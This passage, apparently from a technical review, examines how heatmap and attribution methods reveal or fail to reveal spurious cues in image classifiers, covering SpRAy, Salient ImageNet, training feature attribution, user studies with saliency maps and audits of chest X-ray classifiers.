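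LRP heatmaps for the network highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, they often highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag naming the photograph's owner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer detected the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse.

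These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps that prompted them. The network's heatmaps used LRP's alpha-beta rule, which Sixt and colleagues later found loses much of the information about the class, so the highlights on the horse are weak evidence that the network relies on it. The edits showed that the tag had little effect on the network's prediction, and that result doesn't depend on any LRP rule.

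To find such strategies without inspecting every map, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Measure how similar they are to one another and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to decide which groups are distinct enough to inspect.

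In the simplest kind of spectral clustering, $W_{kl}$ is the similarity between heatmaps $k$ and $l$, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$. The number of zero eigenvalues of $D - W$ is the number of groups with no similarity between them. Suppose heatmaps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do 3 and 4, while 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.1 and the other pairs have none. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large gap between the second and third eigenvalues suggests two groups.

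SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. In one, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other parts of riding scenes. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. For the same reason, SpRAy might miss a watermark that appears in a different place each time.

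SpRAy also found a problem in the convolutional network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the borders. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

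A person still has to decide what the heatmaps in each group have in common. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes this easier for large datasets by plotting the heatmaps in two dimensions, using coordinates from the clustering step. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried SpRAy on handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and everything else was white. The zeros formed two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. This was an easy case because the two cues were very different and each applied to half the images.

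### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from neurons instead of heatmaps. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because earlier work had found that the late-layer neurons of such networks often respond to something a person can recognise. Its last layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons. To find the ones that matter for class $i$, they averaged the activation of each neuron $j$ over the training images that the network assigned to the class, and multiplied the average $\bar{r}_j(i)$ by the neuron's weight in the class score:

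$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1, so it ranks above one with an average activation of 0.4 and a weight of 1.5, which contributes 0.6. Because the last layer is linear, the contributions of all the neurons plus the bias equal the average class score.

Singla and Feizi took the five highest-ranked neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs. For each pair, they showed five crowd workers the five images that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responded. Because a heatmap can cover two things at once, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it, the workers also saw versions of the images altered to activate the neuron more strongly. In the cougar's case, the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

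The workers decided whether the highlighted feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as core if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose either of the other options. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

To extend these labels to more images, Singla and Feizi took, for each neuron, the 65 images with the highest activations among the class's training images. They asked workers to compare the heatmaps for the five strongest and five weakest activations in this set. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images, with heatmaps that serve as masks for the core and spurious regions.

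The masks make it possible to test any classifier, including those trained in the ordinary way. If $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and $z$ is random noise, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Singla and Feizi chose noise to avoid the usual problem with black patches. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the content stays easy to see. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks) correctly. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding it to a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6%.

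For 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. This condition is fairly easy to meet, because the comparison can use whichever core feature matters least. Singla and Feizi also put noise on all the known spurious regions of a class at once, then on all the core regions. Four ordinary networks lost about the same amount of accuracy in both cases.

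Noise leaves the water visible, so the drake result shows that the network is easily disturbed by noise there, which is slightly different from needing water to recognise a drake. The test also used the images in which each feature was strongest, so the drop may be smaller for drakes in general. The features come from the adversarially trained network, so the method can miss a cue that only the ordinary network uses. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their list of spurious features is incomplete and that the method may not find cues without a location, such as a person's gender.

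### Regions of training images

A classifier can also misclassify an image because a cue is missing from it. Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to use the square and often classified pictures of sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, not the corner where the square was missing.

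Their method, training feature attribution, looks for the cause in the training images instead. It first measures how similarly a training image and the test image would change the network's weights $\theta$, using the cosine of the angle between the gradients of their losses:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\;\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\|}$$

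If $S$ is positive, a small training step on the training image also reduces the loss on the test image. The method then differentiates $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a heatmap of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square.

Bacha and George attribute Grad-CAM's failure to the square's absence from the test image. But a map of that image could in principle highlight the empty corner, since adding a square there would probably change the prediction. In their watermark tests, Zhou and colleagues counted such places among those a map should highlight. The example shows a weakness of Grad-CAM, but other methods might have found the corner.

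In a larger test on CIFAR-10, Bacha and George kept only the highest-ranked pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the average colour and took one training step. When they kept 10% of the pixels, the loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for randomly chosen pixels. At 70%, the advantage was no longer statistically clear. This is good evidence that the ranking predicts the effect of one more step, but the training image may have had a different effect earlier in training.

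### Whether people notice a faulty classifier

These methods all rely on a person to recognise that a highlighted feature is a problem. If the person misses it, either the map didn't show it or the person misread the map, and these failures need different fixes.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) first tested the maps on a network trained to tell birds from dogs, with all the birds pasted onto skies and all the dogs onto bamboo forests. The network labelled 97% of pictures of empty skies and forests as the animal paired with that background, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared the maps of 15 methods with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. On SSIM, where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two that did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining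 test, scored below 0.08.

With a second target, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, which Adebayo and colleagues took as evidence that the maps identify the spurious background. But they made each method's target by weighting the ideal map by that method's own map of the background without an animal. The high scores therefore partly show that each method gave similar maps with and without the animal, which a method that ignored the picture would also do.

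They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings included:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
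| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants said the map for the classifier that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. The maps did show the problem, but people were unsure what to do about it. They rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. The same was true when part of the network had random weights and when the dogs belonged to breeds it had never seen. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may rely less on predictions in tasks they know less about than identifying dog breeds.

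Mislabelled training images are also a poor test of the maps. In the birds-and-dogs task, the maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the network had learned the correct label or the wrong one (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). But both maps could be faithful, as with the networks that memorised shuffled labels.

### Cues the user doesn't know about

In those tests the researchers knew what they were looking for, but a developer often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They paired one class with a visual cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They classed a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the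 paired class, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When the researchers knew the cue, they could detect the tag and the stripes with gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but these methods did less well with the blur. To imitate a user who doesn't know the cue, the researchers compared a faulty network's maps of ordinary images with a normal network's maps of the same images. The maps were too similar to reveal the fault reliably. Some maps also seemed to show that a network relied on a cue it ignored.

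They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants were told about the possible cues beforehand. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect the fault if they hadn't been told about the cues. Among those who had been told, the only explanation that helped was a method that measures reliance on a concept the user names, and it helped only when the cue was visible.

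Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether heatmaps contain enough information to tell if a network relies on a particular cue. For each of three cues (a square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on 60 networks it had not seen. It was right 80% of the time for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise, compared with 50% for guessing. On images from the affected class that did not contain the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

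Attribution maps of ordinary images can therefore reveal a fault that people often cannot see. But the classifier that detected the fault had learned from thousands of maps labelled as faulty or normal, all involving the same cue. A developer who has one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such labelled maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the similarity measures in the 2022 study. They made artificial maps that highlighted only the stripe for a faulty network and only the shape for a normal one. The two kinds should have looked completely different, but their SSIM was about 0.99, while maps of pure noise scored 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM near zero for two random images, so the two groups must have prepared or compared their maps differently. An average over the whole picture can hide a difference in a small tag. The similarity scores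 are therefore weak evidence about the maps, but this does not affect the study with people.

Adebayo and colleagues advise users who suspect that a classifier relies on a visible cue to compute maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class associated with it. A map of an X-ray without a hospital tag, for example, cannot highlight the tag.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

If maps help people understand a classifier, they should make its behaviour easier to predict. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested this with 166 people, nearly all of them graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw maps from one of three methods for an ImageNet ResNet-50. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three images of one class with their maps, estimated the network's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six more images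 it would classify correctly. The researchers also scored the maps on seven standard measures, three of which appear in the table:

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
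| Attribution inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated the network's accuracy best, although guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven measures. For single images, Grad-CAM's advantage was statistically clear only against LIME. Participants' trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three kinds of map, so their opinions did not show which maps helped most.

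Every group saw maps, so the study cannot show whether any of the maps helped. ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would be wrong about a quarter of the time on typical images. Unless the chosen images were unusually hard, that person would have made fewer errors than any of the three groups.

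Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps scored well. For guided backpropagation and LIME, estimates were better for classes with better deletion scores, but for LIME, they were worse for classes with better insertion scores. With only 12 classes, one or two unusual ones could produce such patterns.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM helped people predict the answers of one classifier but not of two others. Scores on faithfulness measures did not indicate how useful a map would be. The measures may still be valid, because a faithful map can be hard to read. A map can also be easy to read but contain little relevant information. Guided backpropagation maps, for example, hardly depend on the class.

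In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues compared heatmaps with a much simpler aid: the training images most similar to the new one. Adebayo and colleagues report that the heatmaps were no more effective than these examples. One possible reason is that a similar image with a different label gives people a reason to doubt the prediction, whereas a highlight on the object looks reasonable whether the prediction is right or wrong.

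### Chest X-rays

Hospital staff and outside reviewers increasingly inspect heatmaps before approving a system for reading chest X-rays. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists and found that all seven located disease less accurately than the radiologists. As with object outlines, this result alone doesn't show whether the maps were wrong about which pixels the classifier used.

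Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, using VinDr-CXR, a public dataset in which several radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding. They trained two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer on 15,000 images and produced 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps. Even when the prediction was correct, the share of the attribution inside the boxes was at most 0.153 for any network.

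When a network named the wrong disease, its map often highlighted an area that really was abnormal, and the attribution there was 9.8% above the level calculated for chance. A doctor could easily take the highlight as support for the diagnosis. The map might still be accurate, because a network can use the right area and predict the wrong disease. The doctor's mistake would then be to treat the location as evidence that the label is correct.

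The networks also missed some findings even when the map highlighted the right place. This happened in 51.4% of the transformer's misses, including every missed case of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). But the heart takes up a large part of the picture, so a map can easily overlap with its box by chance. The maps explained only the class that the network ranked highest, so a highlight on the heart may have been evidence for a different disease.

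Zain and colleagues tested the maps by randomising the networks' weights. For one of the convolutional networks, DenseNet-121, the maps before and after had a correlation of 0.512, which narrowly failed the test. The correlation was 0.263 for the other convolutional network and −0.164 for the transformer. Reviewers therefore have more reason to be cautious with DenseNet-121's maps, even when they highlight diseased tissue. The audit used only one dataset, and its rule about the highest-ranked class excluded three important findings, including collapsed lungs. Zain and colleagues recommend such audits alongside ordinary error analysis, which compares the predictions with the correct diagnoses without using heatmaps.
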